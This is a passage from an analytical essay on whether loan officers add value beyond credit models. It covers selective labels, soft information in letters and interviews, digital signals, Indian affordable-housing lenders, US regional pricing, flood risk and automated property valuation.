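A lender can check how an override turned out only when an officer approves an applicant the system refused, because it eventually learns whether she repaid. When an officer refuses applicants the system approved, there are no loans to track, so the lender cannot tell whether 50 such refusals prevented 50 defaults or none.

*The Selective Labels Problem* named this difficulty, using bail as the example. A court can find out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases him. The cases with known outcomes are not a random sample, because the judge chose them.

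Judging a model only on the loans a lender has approved can be very misleading. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses unusually good data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and approved some applications at random. Among the 39,579 loans approved in the normal way, 39 percent went bad, meaning the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row. Among the 1,967 approved at random, 66 percent went bad.

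Lenders often estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, a practice called "reject inference". Kozodoi and colleagues found that it helped only modestly. Their best method lowered the share of bad loans among the applicants a model would approve from 23.9 to 22.1 percent. Assuming that every refused applicant would have defaulted raised that share to 31.4 percent.

Overrides make it harder to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid. If a fixed model makes every decision, a statistician knows why each refused applicant is missing from the repayment data. When an officer refuses someone because of a remark in an interview, the reason may not be in the data. Learning to defer, in which a model learns which cases to pass to a human, has the same problem. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out, nobody can measure the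 accuracy of either the human or the machine on cases without outcomes.

### How a lender can find out

The most direct remedy is to approve a random sample of the files the officer would have refused. She first records her decision on every file, and the lender then makes the sampled loans. Whether those borrowers repay shows how many of her refusals were wrong.

Approving 500 files at a score of 12 percent would lose about $400,000 on average. The lender could expect some 60 defaults, about 6 of them among the 100 applicants with good explanations, which would be barely enough to show that these applicants differ from the rest. At a score of 10.5 percent, where each loan loses $200 on average, the same experiment would cost $100,000. *Profitable Bandits* (2018) describes the lender's dilemma as a choice between using a client to improve its risk estimates and acting on the estimates it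 already has. The borrowers also take a risk, since some will default on loans they would otherwise not have had. I would be much more comfortable with this experiment for small consumer loans than for mortgages.

A cheaper remedy uses differences in strictness between officers. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes how researchers used the random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops a related method and names lending as another setting with the same problem.

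Suppose a lender randomly gives 1,000 files to each of two officers. The strict one approves 600 and sees 30 defaults, while the lenient one approves 700 and sees 44. If the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one does, her extra 100 loans brought 14 extra defaults. That 14 percent default rate is above the 10 percent break-even, so the strict officer was right to refuse those applicants. The lender made no loans just for the experiment, but it still doesn't know how often the people both officers would refuse would default.

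When neither kind of randomness is available, a lender can calculate a range for the default rate of refused applicants instead of a single number. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) does this by assuming a limit on how much the unrecorded reasons for past decisions could matter. For example, if approved borrowers with similar records default at 8 percent, and refused applicants are at least as risky but no more than twice as risky, the refused applicants' default rate lies between 8 and 16 percent. This range includes the break-even rate, so the lender can't tell whether the refusals were profitable.

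Once the lender has outcome data, it can test whether its officers add anything to the model. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) pairs cases that look the same in the recorded data and swaps the human decisions within each pair. If the officer is only guessing between the two cases, swapping should help about as often as it hurts. If swapping usually makes the decisions worse, the officer must be using information that isn't in the data.

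They applied the test to emergency room doctors deciding whether to hospitalize patients with intestinal bleeding. The doctors were right 55 percent of the time, while a simple cutoff on a standard risk score was right 79 percent of the time. A hospital that looked only at accuracy might have replaced the doctors. But among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs to the risk score, swapping the decisions made them worse in 42 pairs and better in only 2. The doctors were clearly using information that the score lacked, even though they were less accurate overall. (They also had good reason to hospitalize too many people, since sending a bleeding patient home can be fatal.)

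The hospital could run this test because it could see what happened to most patients, including whether those sent home came back. A lender would have to approve some applicants at random to get similar data on the people it would otherwise refuse. The test also works less well when each file contains hundreds of facts, because few applicants then match closely.

An officer could pass the test even if her reviews were not worth their cost. Among applicants scored at a 4 percent risk of default, she might be excellent at distinguishing those who will default at a rate of 2 percent from those who will default at 6 percent. She would pass easily, but the lender should approve both groups without paying for her opinion.

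## What can a person learn from documents, explanations and behaviour?

A reviewer rarely beats a good model by rereading the same numbers. She needs information the model hasn't used, which she might find in the borrower's documents, in a conversation, or in how the borrower fills in the application. Software can now read much of this material too, which weakens the old claim that only a person can understand context.

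### Bank statements and letters

The hospital technician's credit report shows that she stopped paying two cards three years ago. Her bank statements might show that her paychecks had stopped a few weeks earlier and that she kept paying rent every month. An underwriter could conclude that she protected her housing when money ran out, which matters a lot to a mortgage lender.

Bank statements are also useful when income is irregular. Suppose a roofer deposits $9,000 a month for the summer half of the year and $2,000 a month for the winter half. His average is $5,500 a month, but three summer statements would show $9,000 a month and three winter ones $2,000. An underwriter who knows the trade asks for a full year of statements. Software can average twelve months just as well if somebody has set it up to collect them. The underwriter and the software can each mistake a loan from the roofer's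 brother for a customer's payment, because both appear on the statement as deposits.

Researchers usually use the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well such information predicts default. The AUC is the chance that a score rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. It is 50 percent for random guessing and 100 percent for perfect prediction. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, cite two German studies that added everything the bank knew about its customers to a credit bureau's score. The AUC rose by 8.8 points at one large bank and by 11.9 points across 296 savings banks. Those gains came from income and demographic data as well as account records, so they overstate what bank statements alone would add.

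Until recently, somebody had to convert a bank statement into fields, such as the average balance or the number of overdrafts, before a model could use it. Language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, can read the statement itself. They can also read the technician's letter, pick out the dates of her surgery and check them against the months without a paycheck. They still make the kinds of mistakes that MortarBench found in mortgage files.

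Reading a file correctly is also different from predicting whether the borrower will repay, and there is much less public evidence about prediction. Some recent work uses the new tools for other tasks. In *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026), a conventional statistical model scores loans from the online lender Lending Club using 18 standard fields, such as income and recent delinquencies, with an AUC of 71 percent. Other software then explains the score and looks up the relevant lending policy, and a person makes the decision. The prototype never reads anything the applicant wrote, so we can't tell from its results whether a letter would have improved the prediction.

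### Conversation

Documents mostly describe the past. The University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis*, a news release about why default models failed, gives examples of what a lender might learn by talking to a borrower, such as how secure her job is and whether she expects any large expenses. An officer who visits a small shop can see whether it has customers and full shelves.

An interview is useful because the officer can follow up on an answer. If the technician mentions that her leave was unpaid, the officer can ask whether she needs a second operation and whether her employer would pay her this time. But an officer may also mistake nervousness for dishonesty, or trust an applicant because he is confident and went to the same school as the officer. A model can use a transcript of the interview or a rating that the officer enters afterward, but a rating of 4 out of 5 for "reliability"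 contains almost no information about why the officer chose it.

There is some evidence that involving loan officers reduces defaults. *When Words Sweat* (Netzer, Lemaire and Herzenstein, 2019) cites a study by Agarwal and Hauswald (2010) that found a significant reduction, both because officers screened applicants better and because borrowers felt more committed to repaying. That commitment doesn't depend on what the officer learns about the borrower, so a lender that replaced the officer with an AI might lose it even if the AI understood everything the borrower said.

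### What strangers read in a loan request

Prosper, an American website where individuals lend to one another, provides an unusually good test of how well people judge borrowers. In its early years, a borrower could request up to $25,000, write freely about herself and add a picture. Lenders saw her income, her past delinquencies and a broad credit category, but not her exact credit score. They bid against each other, so the final interest rate reflected their collective view of the risk.

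Iyer, Khwaja and colleagues (2016), in *Screening Peers Softly*, studied 194,033 of these requests from 2007 and 2008, of which lenders funded 17,212. About 31 percent of the funded borrowers defaulted. The interest rate the lenders set predicted default with an AUC of 68.2 percent, compared with 62.5 percent for the exact credit score, which the lenders couldn't see. Guessing would achieve 50 percent, and the lenders' improvement over guessing was 45 percent larger than the credit score's.

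The lenders also had plenty of hard information, so this doesn't prove that amateurs are good judges of character. A statistical model that used all the standard financial data did better than the lenders, reaching 71.0 percent. The model had an unfair advantage, because the researchers built it with knowledge of how loans from the same period turned out. The lenders came closer to it when it had to predict later loans from earlier ones. The typical funded loan also had 60 lenders, whose individual mistakes could partly cancel out, which can't happen when an underwriter works alone.

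Iyer and colleagues removed from each interest rate everything their coded data could explain, to find out what lenders had learned from the pictures and text. The remainder still predicted default, with an AUC of about 54 percent among borrowers in the weaker credit categories. The effect is small, and some of it may be hard information that the equations failed to remove, but it is fairly direct evidence that lenders noticed something the researchers had not coded. Such cues mattered relatively more for weaker borrowers, mainly because the standard financial data predicted their behavior less well.

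Netzer and colleagues then showed that machine learning could extract more information from the same kind of text. They trained a combination of five models on the words and word pairs that borrowers used most in 19,446 funded Prosper loans from nearly the same period. The text alone predicted default with an AUC of 66.7 percent, compared with 70.7 percent for financial and demographic data and 72.6 percent for the two together. Using the text to help choose loans would have earned an extra $57,571 on a million dollars of lending.

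The financial data included the final interest rate, which the lenders had set after they had the chance to read every word. The text still improved the prediction, so the lenders had not fully used it. The claim that only people can read context in written material was therefore already doubtful when the best available method was counting words.

The words borrowers used suggest where lenders misjudged them. Borrowers who defaulted wrote more often about God, their families and hardship, and they pleaded for help. Lenders were wary of "need help" but too generous toward people who wrote "god bless" or mentioned payday loans. They were also more wary of phrases such as "explain why" than the later defaults justified.

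However, word counts can be unfair to an honest applicant. One group of words that was less common in repaid loans included "medical", "family" and "divorce". The technician's account of her surgery might therefore count against her in such a model, although a reviewer with the hospital's letter could count it in her favor. A modern language model can at least distinguish an illness that ended three years ago from one that has just begun.

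### Device, time of day and typing errors

Applicants give some signals without meaning to. Berg and colleagues studied 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture store that shipped goods first and gave customers 14 days to pay. They counted a customer as in default if the store sent the bill to a collection agency after three reminders. For each order, the store recorded ten facts, including the customer's device, email provider and time of purchase.

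| Customers with a credit score | Default rate |
|---|---|
| All | 0.9% |
| Ordered from a desktop computer | 0.7% |
| Ordered from a mobile phone | 2.1% |
| Ordered at night | 2.0% |
| Mistyped their email address | 5.1% |
| Used a Mac and an address from T-Online, a premium internet provider | 0.4% |
| Used an Android device and a Yahoo address | 4.3% |

A person would probably misjudge these signals. A mistyped address looks careless, and customers who made that mistake were more than five times as likely not to pay, but about 95 in 100 of them still paid. Working out how much weight a typing error deserves takes thousands of past orders, and the answer may not apply to another lender. Netzer and colleagues counted spelling mistakes on Prosper and found that an extra one made almost no difference after they accounted for the borrower's credit grade and other facts.

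A model can weigh such signals easily. The ten facts together had an AUC of 69.6 percent, slightly better than the credit bureau's score. Combining the two raised it to 73.6 percent, because the signals and the score were almost unrelated. The studies used different conventional data for comparison:

| New evidence | New evidence alone | Conventional data alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
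| Simple facts about Prosper requests, such as their length | Not reported | 71.0% (financial data) | 71.4% |
| Words in Prosper requests | 66.7% | 70.7% (financial and demographic data) | 72.6% |
| Device, timing and typing of furniture buyers | 69.6% | 68.3% (one credit score) | 73.6% |

The furniture study shows the largest gain partly because it had the weakest baseline, a single credit score. The first two rows cover the same website at about the same time, and the text added more when researchers counted its words than when they measured features such as its length. How much information a model fails to capture from a document depends heavily on how someone has coded the document.

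These results are less informative about mortgages. The average furniture order was €318, and the store knew within about four months whether the customer had paid. Customers with good digital signals tended to have better credit scores a year or so later, which suggests that the signals capture something lasting. But the time of an application may not reflect credit risk, since a technician who applies for a mortgage at 2 a.m. may have just finished a night shift. The store had already refused credit to anyone with a predicted default rate above 10 percent, so the riskiest customers are missing from the data. Wang (2019), in *Discussion of "On the Rise of FinTechs"*, also raised customer selection and relevance to long-term loans, but only as minor issues.

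### Coaching, gaming and protected traits

Once applicants know what a lender rewards, they can imitate it. Berg and colleagues point out that a signal stays useful only if risky borrowers find it expensive or difficult to copy. For example, a risky borrower can wait until the afternoon to apply without spending anything, but would have to spend a lot to buy the newest phone.

Borrowers on Prosper had to name the highest interest rate they would accept, and Iyer and colleagues found that this was the most useful soft signal. A low maximum suggested confidence, but it also increased the chance that nobody would fund the loan. Risky borrowers found the signal harder to copy because they had fewer other places to borrow.

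Netzer and colleagues thought that writing style would be hard to fake as well, because people choose pronouns and tenses largely without thinking. That was reasonable in 2019, but an applicant can now ask a chatbot to write the whole letter, and the lender can then learn very little about her from its pronouns. Applicants could also get coaching before chatbots existed. Prosper recommended that borrowers list certain monthly expenses, and a mortgage broker can easily tell a client what an underwriter likes to hear.

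Using a chatbot to write a letter isn't evidence of dishonesty, and it may help an honest applicant who writes poorly. Reviewers should ignore the letter's style and check its facts against documents from a third party, such as an employer or a hospital, because forging those documents is harder and riskier than improving the letter's prose.

Applicants who can't fake a signal may change their behavior instead. Berg and colleagues mention a scoring model that rejects people who write a lot about their souls on Facebook, and they worry that borrowers will become afraid to express themselves online. (EU consumer credit rules now bar lenders from using social-network data.)

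Some signals are also proxies for traits that lenders are not allowed to use. "God bless" is a clue to religion, and an email provider can be a clue to age. In the furniture data, the apparent safety of T-Online customers shrank by roughly a quarter when Berg and colleagues accounted for age, region and the month of the order. They warned that digital signals might also be proxies for race or sex, but did not test this.

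Netzer and colleagues partly addressed this problem by coding race, sex and age from borrowers' photographs and including them in their model, so the improvement from the text did not come only from words that revealed those traits. US law forbids a lender to put race or sex into its model. If the lender adds the text, the model can use whatever the words reveal about both. The same can happen in a telephone interview, where the officer hears the applicant's accent.

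### Why soft information gets lost

Even when an officer learns something useful, the lender may not be able to act on it. *Information Production and Capital Allocation* (Stein, 2000) defines soft information more strictly than usual, as information that only the person who produced it can verify. A loan officer may come to believe that the owner of a small company is honest and hardworking but be unable to prove it in a report to his superiors. Stein later traced this idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek.

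Suppose a loan officer works in Little Rock, Arkansas. If he runs his own small bank, he can lend to the people he has learned to trust, so getting to know them is worth the effort. If he works for a large bank, someone above him may decide that prospects are better in Tulsa and cut his budget. His knowledge would then be wasted, and because he can foresee this, he learns less about his customers.

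Hard information has the opposite effect. An officer who can prove that his borrowers are good may win a larger budget, so a big bank can give him more reason to investigate. Stein offers this difference as an explanation for why banks often cut lending to small businesses after a merger. Mortgages suit large banks better because mortgage decisions depend mainly on facts such as the income on a tax return.

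Officers in a large bank may also spend too much time turning what they know into reports. Some of these reports reach the people who decide. In *Can soft information survive organizational distance?*, Cerchiello, Filomeni and colleagues study text that loan officers collect about businesses and send to headquarters. An AI could read thousands of such reports, but it couldn't verify an officer's statement that a business's owner is honest.

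Selling loans creates a similar problem. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) studied American subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit, from 1997 to 2006. Lenders were selling more of these mortgages to investors, who could see a borrower's credit score but not what a loan officer had learned about her. Investors wouldn't pay extra for careful screening they couldn't observe, so lenders had little reason to do it.

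The interest rates are consistent with this account. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3 percent of the variation in rates in 1997 and almost 50 percent by 2006. In the published version, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) conclude that lenders came to set rates based only on the information they reported to investors.

Rajan and colleagues then built a default model from the loans of 1997 to 2000 and applied it to later loans. It predicted too few defaults, and its errors grew as lenders sold more loans. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small down payments, for whom an officer's knowledge should matter most. They were smaller when borrowers had fully documented their income and assets.

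Falling house prices probably explain part of the failure, but the model also underpredicted defaults on loans made between 2001 and 2004, while prices were rising. About half of the error remained after the researchers allowed for changes in house prices and kept updating the model. Lost information is therefore a plausible cause, though the researchers inferred the loss from interest rates and defaults and did not observe loan officers at work.

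A lender could repeat this mistake by automating its own reviews. Among the applicants whom the model scored at 12 percent, the fifth who had a good explanation defaulted at only 6 percent. If reviewers approved only that fifth for several years, a new model trained on the resulting loans, without the explanations, would predict a 6 percent default rate for all files with these numbers. If the lender then dismissed the reviewers and let the new model approve every such file, it would be lending to the same mix of applicants without anyone screening them. Twelve percent of the borrowers would default, and the lender would lose an average of $800 per loan.

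### Unread and unrecorded information

Lenders should distinguish "soft information" that is already in the file from soft information that isn't. Documents such as a technician's letter or a roofer's statements are in the file, but in a form that older models couldn't use. AI can now read them, so a lender that keeps reviewers only for this purpose should test whether they still read them better than AI does.

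Other information isn't in any file. If the technician's hospital plans to close her department, a model can't learn this from her pay stubs, so someone has to ask her. An AI agent can also do this and follow up on her answer. But an agent with only a telephone line can't walk through the roofer's yard, and some borrowers may tell a person things they wouldn't tell a machine.

The person asking questions needs the time and authority to act on the answers. A reviewer with 20 minutes per file has little reason to call the technician if the reviewer isn't allowed to approve the loan based on what the technician says. Under Freddie Mac's rules, the call is useful mainly because it can produce a document. The technician may not know that a letter from her employer could shorten her wait, and so won't send one unless someone tells her.

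## How should local and economic circumstances count?

Two applicants with the same income, debts and credit score can pose different risks because of where they live. Suppose each has an 8 percent chance of defaulting. One lives in a large city, and the other lives in a town where a paper mill employs much of the workforce and has a 10 percent chance of closing. Among 100 such borrowers in the city, about 8 default whatever happens to any single employer. Among 100 in the mill town, 4 default if the mill stays open and 44 if it closes. The average is still 8, but a lender with most of its loans in the town might not survive the closure.

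House prices would also fall because many laid-off workers would be selling at once, so the lender would lose more on each default. If the lender gains $4,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $36,000 on one that defaults, it breaks even at a default probability of 10 percent. If the average loss in the mill town is $56,000, the break-even probability there is only 6.7 percent. The lender should then approve the applicant in the city and refuse the one in the town, even though the model has scored both correctly.

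Local knowledge can also count in an applicant's favor. A fisherman may normally go three months without a deposit in winter, though the same gap would suggest that an office worker had lost her job. MicroSave's *Affordable housing finance addressing the last mile challenge* (2026) points out that street vendors, artisans and shopkeepers often earn steadily over time, but their cash flows rarely fit assessments designed for salaried workers.

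### A shopkeeper without payslips

Investec's *Lending to the Informal*, a presentation on lending to small Indian businesses, outlines how a lender can estimate the income of someone who has no payslips. It isn't specifically about home loans, but a shopkeeper's income doesn't depend on what the loan is for.

A loan officer visits her grocery shop and values the stock, category by category. He estimates how quickly each category sells and what profit it earns, then subtracts the shop's expenses. With invented figures, in rupees, the calculation might look like this:

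| Goods | Stock at cost | Times sold per month | Monthly cost of goods sold | Markup | Monthly gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staples and oil | 60,000 | 2 | 120,000 | 8% | 9,600 |
| Soap and packaged goods | 40,000 | 1.5 | 60,000 | 12% | 7,200 |
| Snacks and drinks | 20,000 | 3 | 60,000 | 20% | 12,000 |
| Total | 120,000 | | 240,000 | | 28,800 |

If rent, electricity and a helper cost 10,800 rupees a month, she earns 18,000. A 15-year loan of 600,000 at 13 percent interest would cost her about 7,600 a month, or 42 percent of her income.

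The speed of sales is the least reliable number, because the officer can't see it in a single visit. If everything sells a quarter more slowly than she told him, gross profit falls to 21,600 rupees. Her expenses stay the same, so her income falls by 40 percent, to 10,800, and loan repayments would take 70 percent of it. The officer therefore asks her suppliers how much she buys. A shop that sells as much as she says needs about 240,000 rupees of new goods a month, and one that sells a quarter less needs 180,000. He could also use the suppliers' records to detect a shopkeeper who had filled her shelves with a cousin's goods for the day.

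To estimate a tea shop's daily sales, the officer starts with how much milk it uses. At the presentation's standard of 30 milliliters per cup, six liters makes 200 cups, which would bring in 2,000 rupees at 10 rupees each.

The officer may be careless or inflate the figures to get a loan approved. The presentation lists wrong judgment and staff integrity among the lender's main challenges, and a separate team reviews a 20 percent sample for incorrect assessments and fabricated documents. The team can make these checks because the officer has recorded stock, margins and purchases rather than an opinion that the shopkeeper is hardworking. Software could do the same arithmetic and flag a shop with implausible margins, but somebody still has to count the stock or verify it another way.

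### India's affordable-housing lenders

India has an industry of home lenders that use such visits to assess borrowers. According to FSG's *State of the Low-Income Housing Finance Market 2018* (2018), banks were reluctant to serve city workers who couldn't document their income, so in 2009 a team began promoting home loans based on field assessment. The team helped start Micro Housing Finance Company, and others soon copied the model. FSG's target customers earned about $230 to $770 a month.

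The newspaper Dawn followed one of the company's applicants and found people in the loop at every stage. After an initial interview, a credit officer from Mumbai interviewed him again, a verification officer visited him, and a five-member committee approved the loan. The company eventually approved nearly 95 percent of applications, apparently because families worked out whether they could afford a home before applying. Since it refused so few, the visits may have done more to establish how much each family could borrow than to keep bad borrowers out.

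Such lenders now serve nearly a third of the borrowers of India's housing finance companies, according to the rating agency ICRA in *Affordable Housing Finance Companies* (2025). Aadhar Housing Finance's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) describes how one of the larger ones divides the work. Aadhar has 626 branches and an average loan of 1.1 million rupees, roughly $12,000. A central office processes applications from salaried customers, while branch staff assess other applicants' income and business cash flow on the spot. Aadhar's own engineers inspect the property, and lawyers check who owns it. Another unit screens the documents, investigates selected cases in the field, and monitors a sample of loans after they are paid out.

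Aadhar has automated lending most for borrowers with the best documents, and it processes and approves loans digitally for people with formal salaries. Its AI also produces risk scores and fraud warnings, and ranks overdue accounts by how likely the borrower is to catch up, so that field staff know whom to visit first. The company lists "human-in-loop controls" and override tracking among the system's features, but those labels don't show which decisions must wait for a person. Managers at Aavas, a competitor, plan only small continuing investments in AI for underwriting and other work, according to the stockbroker IDBI Direct (2026).

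Assessing informal income is harder to automate. Business Today (2025) reports that some Indian models use applicants' digital footprints, behavior and location to predict whether they can and will repay. It also quotes a warning that true repayment capacity and existing debts remain difficult to assess. For example, a phone's location can confirm that a shopkeeper is at her shop every day, but not what she sells there.

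Field assessment is expensive. CareEdge Ratings' *Affordable Housing Finance, projecting steady growth* reports that affordable-housing lenders spend about 3.5 percent of their assets a year on running costs, compared with 1.25 to 1.5 percent for lenders to wealthier customers. On an average Aadhar loan, the difference would be about 22,000 to 25,000 rupees a year. Not all of it pays for assessing income, since the lenders also need branches and staff to collect overdue payments. Borrowers pay much of the cost through higher interest rates.

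The default record looks good. Nearly 60 percent of these lenders' loans by value go to self-employed people, yet CareEdge Ratings puts bad loans at only 1.5 to 2 percent of the total. Aadhar's share of bad loans was 1.08 percent in March 2026. At Aptus, where self-employed borrowers account for about 80 percent of the portfolio, the share rose from 1.18 to 1.45 percent in a year, according to CareEdge Ratings' *Aptus Value Housing Finance India Limited* (2026). Other Aptus borrowers were less far behind, and loans at least a month overdue made up 6.21 percent of the total.

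These figures do not prove that the officers estimate income accurately. About 77 percent of Aptus's lending is for less than half the property's value. A borrower who could lose a home worth more than twice her loan has a strong reason to keep paying, even if the officer overestimated her income. Nobody has compared these borrowers with similar ones whom a lender approved without a visit, so the effect of the visits is unknown.

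Rapid growth also makes a lender's bad-loan rate look better, because new loans have had little time to go bad. If a lender's portfolio grows by 20 percent a year and all its bad loans are more than three years old, bad loans that make up 1.5 percent of the portfolio today would equal about 2.6 percent of the portfolio three years ago. ICRA's *Affordable Housing Finance* (2026) notes that the effects of aging loans have yet to fully appear. Some strain is already visible in small loans secured by property the borrower already owns. Free Press Journal's *Affordable Housing Finance Growth Set To Ease To 21% In FY26-27* (2026) reports that lenders have tightened underwriting of such loans.

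A lender that knows its region well also tends to lend too much of its money there. Three southern states account for about 91 percent of Aptus's portfolio, and CareEdge Ratings attributes part of the recent rise in Aptus's bad loans to weaker collections in certain areas.

### Why US systems ignore the neighborhood

The systems behind most US mortgages would not be allowed to use the location data that some Indian lenders use, because a neighborhood or zip code can act as a proxy for race or ethnicity, as Bhutta and colleagues explain. The Federal Housing Finance Agency reviews Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems every quarter for compliance with fair lending law.

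For decades, US lenders and government agencies marked Black neighborhoods as bad risks and withheld mortgages from people who lived there, a practice known as redlining. Many cities remain segregated, so a model could often predict an applicant's race from zip code alone.

Adding the zip code might still make a model more accurate. Suppose borrowers in one neighborhood default at 10 percent and similar borrowers elsewhere in the city at 5 percent. A model that uses location would score the hospital technician as riskier if she bought a condominium in the first neighborhood, even though she works across town and her job has nothing to do with her neighbors' financial troubles. If past discrimination in lending and hiring helped cause those troubles, the model would put her at a disadvantage because of it again.

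The ban leaves room for some local knowledge. An underwriter can still ask whether the technician's department will close, because a closure would affect her income. But fair lending law applies to underwriters as well as software, so an underwriter may not count a general distrust of "that side of town" against an applicant. A lender that wants reviewers to consider local conditions should therefore require them to record a specific fact, such as an announced layoff, and how it affects this borrower.

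### One price for the whole country

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also ignore local risk when they set prices. *Regional Redistribution through the US Mortgage Market* (Hurst, Keys and colleagues, 2016) showed that high local default rates predicted more defaults later, even among borrowers with similar credit scores and down payments. Interest rates on loans sold to the two companies were higher for borrowers with lower scores or smaller down payments, but did not vary with this predictable regional risk.

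Lenders could tell where default risk was higher. Hurst and colleagues studied "prime jumbo" mortgages, which are too large for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to buy but go to borrowers with comparable credit scores and down payments. Interest rates on these loans rose sharply with the expected local default rate. The same pattern held when they compared loans just above and just below the size limit, so differences between borrowers are less likely to explain the result.

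They concluded that political pressure was the most reasonable explanation. The two companies had tried several times to adopt policies that varied by place, but gave up after objections from Congress, real estate agents and community groups. Private lenders couldn't easily undercut them in the safer regions, because the companies' government backing and size kept rates on the loans they bought about 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points below those on similar jumbo loans.

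Uniform pricing moves money from strong regions to weak ones. Hurst and colleagues calculated what borrowers would have paid on every loan made from 2007 to 2009 if Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had priced local risk as the private market did. They added up the differences and found that uniform pricing had shifted $14.5 billion in payments between regions.

A fuller model that included the effect of interest rates on local incomes and house prices estimated the transfer at about $47 billion. The policy was equivalent to a one-time tax of $1,000 per household in a region doing much better than average, and to a one-time payment of $900 to each household in a region doing much worse. It affected middle-income households most, since the poorest rarely own homes and the richest have little mortgage debt.

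These amounts depend on how private lenders would have priced the risk, but they show that ignoring location costs some households money. That does not necessarily make the policy a mistake, because it works like insurance. When a town's mill is in trouble, households there get cheaper credit than their risk would justify, and households elsewhere pay for it. An underwriter at one lender is in no position to decide how much regions should support each other, so it makes sense to leave that decision to Congress and the agencies.

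### Flood risk that the maps miss

Flooding threatens a property whoever buys it. The US government publishes flood maps, and mortgage applicants in zones marked high-risk must buy flood insurance. But the zones have sharp boundaries, and some maps are out of date. Winnie, Texas, is officially outside the floodplain but has flooded repeatedly since 2008, according to Harvard Magazine's *Risky Lending in Flood Zones*.

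*Flood Risk Outside Flood Zones* (2024), a Liberty Street Economics post by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared the official flood maps with a commercial estimate of each property's risk. The maps left out 36 percent of the riskiest 1 percent of properties and 74 percent of the riskiest 10 percent. In 2021, lenders made more than $600 billion in mortgages in areas with high flood risk but no flood map.

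Lenders seem to know about some of this risk. Harvard Magazine describes a study in which Jesse Keenan and Jacob Bradt found that local lenders along the southeastern and Gulf coasts were selling off mortgages exposed to rising seas. These lenders may know better than national banks which streets flood. But they also have most of their loans on the same stretch of coast, which gives them more reason to sell even if they know nothing extra.

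The New York Fed economists examined more than 13 million applications to buy homes outside mapped flood zones. A property with unmapped flood risk was about 1 percentage point less likely to get a mortgage, and the effect was about twice as large in low-income areas. Very large banks cut their lending, while small local banks kept lending but were more than 2 percentage points more likely to sell the risky loans or package them for investors.

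The largest banks pulled back most, perhaps because they had better data, so local knowledge is not the only way to detect flood risk. The effect also shrank when the economists compared properties within the same small area, which suggests that some lenders judge the area as a whole instead of the individual house. These lenders may therefore treat a house on a hill as a flood risk because nearby houses are by the river.

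Selling the loan protects the lender but not the borrower. She still owns a house that may flood, and she may have no flood insurance because the house is outside the mapped zones where it is required. If she defaults on a loan that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac has bought, that company bears the loss, and taxpayers may end up covering it.

Lenders are more careful when they have to keep some of the risk. Sastry (2026), in *Who Bears Flood Risk*, studied this using changes to Florida's flood maps and the cap on flood insurance payouts. If a policy pays at most $250,000 on a house that would cost $400,000 to rebuild, a flood could leave the lender with a loan larger than the payout and the value of the damaged house combined. Sastry found that lenders in this position demanded larger down payments. Borrowers in flood zones then fell behind on payments no more often than those outside, but they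 were also richer and had better credit. Lenders had controlled the risk partly by making it harder for poorer households to buy there.

### What is the house worth?

Every mortgage also involves a judgment about the property, whose value determines how much the lender could recover after a default. This judgment brings location back into the decision. An underwriting system that is not allowed to consider the technician's neighborhood still uses her loan-to-value ratio, and the property's value depends heavily on the neighborhood.

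A human appraiser usually inspects the home, finds similar homes that sold nearby recently, and adjusts their prices for the differences. For the technician's condominium, she might find a unit that sold for $255,000 without a parking space and add $8,000 for parking, then find one that sold for $268,000 with a new kitchen and subtract $10,000. The adjusted prices are $263,000 and $258,000, so a value of $260,000 would be reasonable.

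An automated valuation model learns such adjustments from thousands of sales. *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction* (2023) explains that most of these models estimate a home's price from characteristics such as location, size and number of bedrooms. Many now use large collections of decision trees, which can learn, for example, that a third bedroom adds more in one district than in another.

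According to *The Architecture of Trust* (2025), the best valuation models can have a median error below 5 percent in markets with plenty of recent sales, but they quickly get worse for unusual properties, in places with few sales, and when conditions change fast. Even a median error of 5 percent means that half the estimates are off by more than that.

*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property taxes, notes that researchers have repeatedly found models more accurate than the alternatives at valuing homes, although only 16 percent of US tax assessors' offices used them in 2019. Many of the other offices rely on tables that assign a value to each attribute of a home. This is limited evidence about mortgages, because outperforming a table is easier than outperforming an appraiser who has walked through the home.

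A lender needs to know when the model is likely to be wrong, and these models rarely come with reliable error ranges. Conformal prediction is one way to add them. An analyst takes sales that the model has not seen, measures how far it missed each price, and chooses a margin that would have covered, say, 90 percent of them. The spatial version gives more weight to sales near the property. Suppose the margin is 6 percent in the technician's part of the city and 25 percent in a remote valley:

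| Location | Estimate | 90% range | Loan-to-value ratio on a $234,000 loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | $260,000 | $244,400 to $275,600 | 85% to 96% |
| Remote valley | $260,000 | $195,000 to $325,000 | 72% to 120% |

The lender could accept the model's value in the city and send an appraiser to the valley, where the loan might exceed the value of the house. If the valley had few sales, even the 25 percent margin would be a rough guess. The size of the loan relative to the home's value also matters. If an Indian lender financed 45 percent of a home's estimated value and the home were worth 20 percent less than estimated, the loan would still be only about 56 percent of its actual value, so a second valuation would seldom change the lender's decision.

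### Appraisers, waivers and the price on the contract

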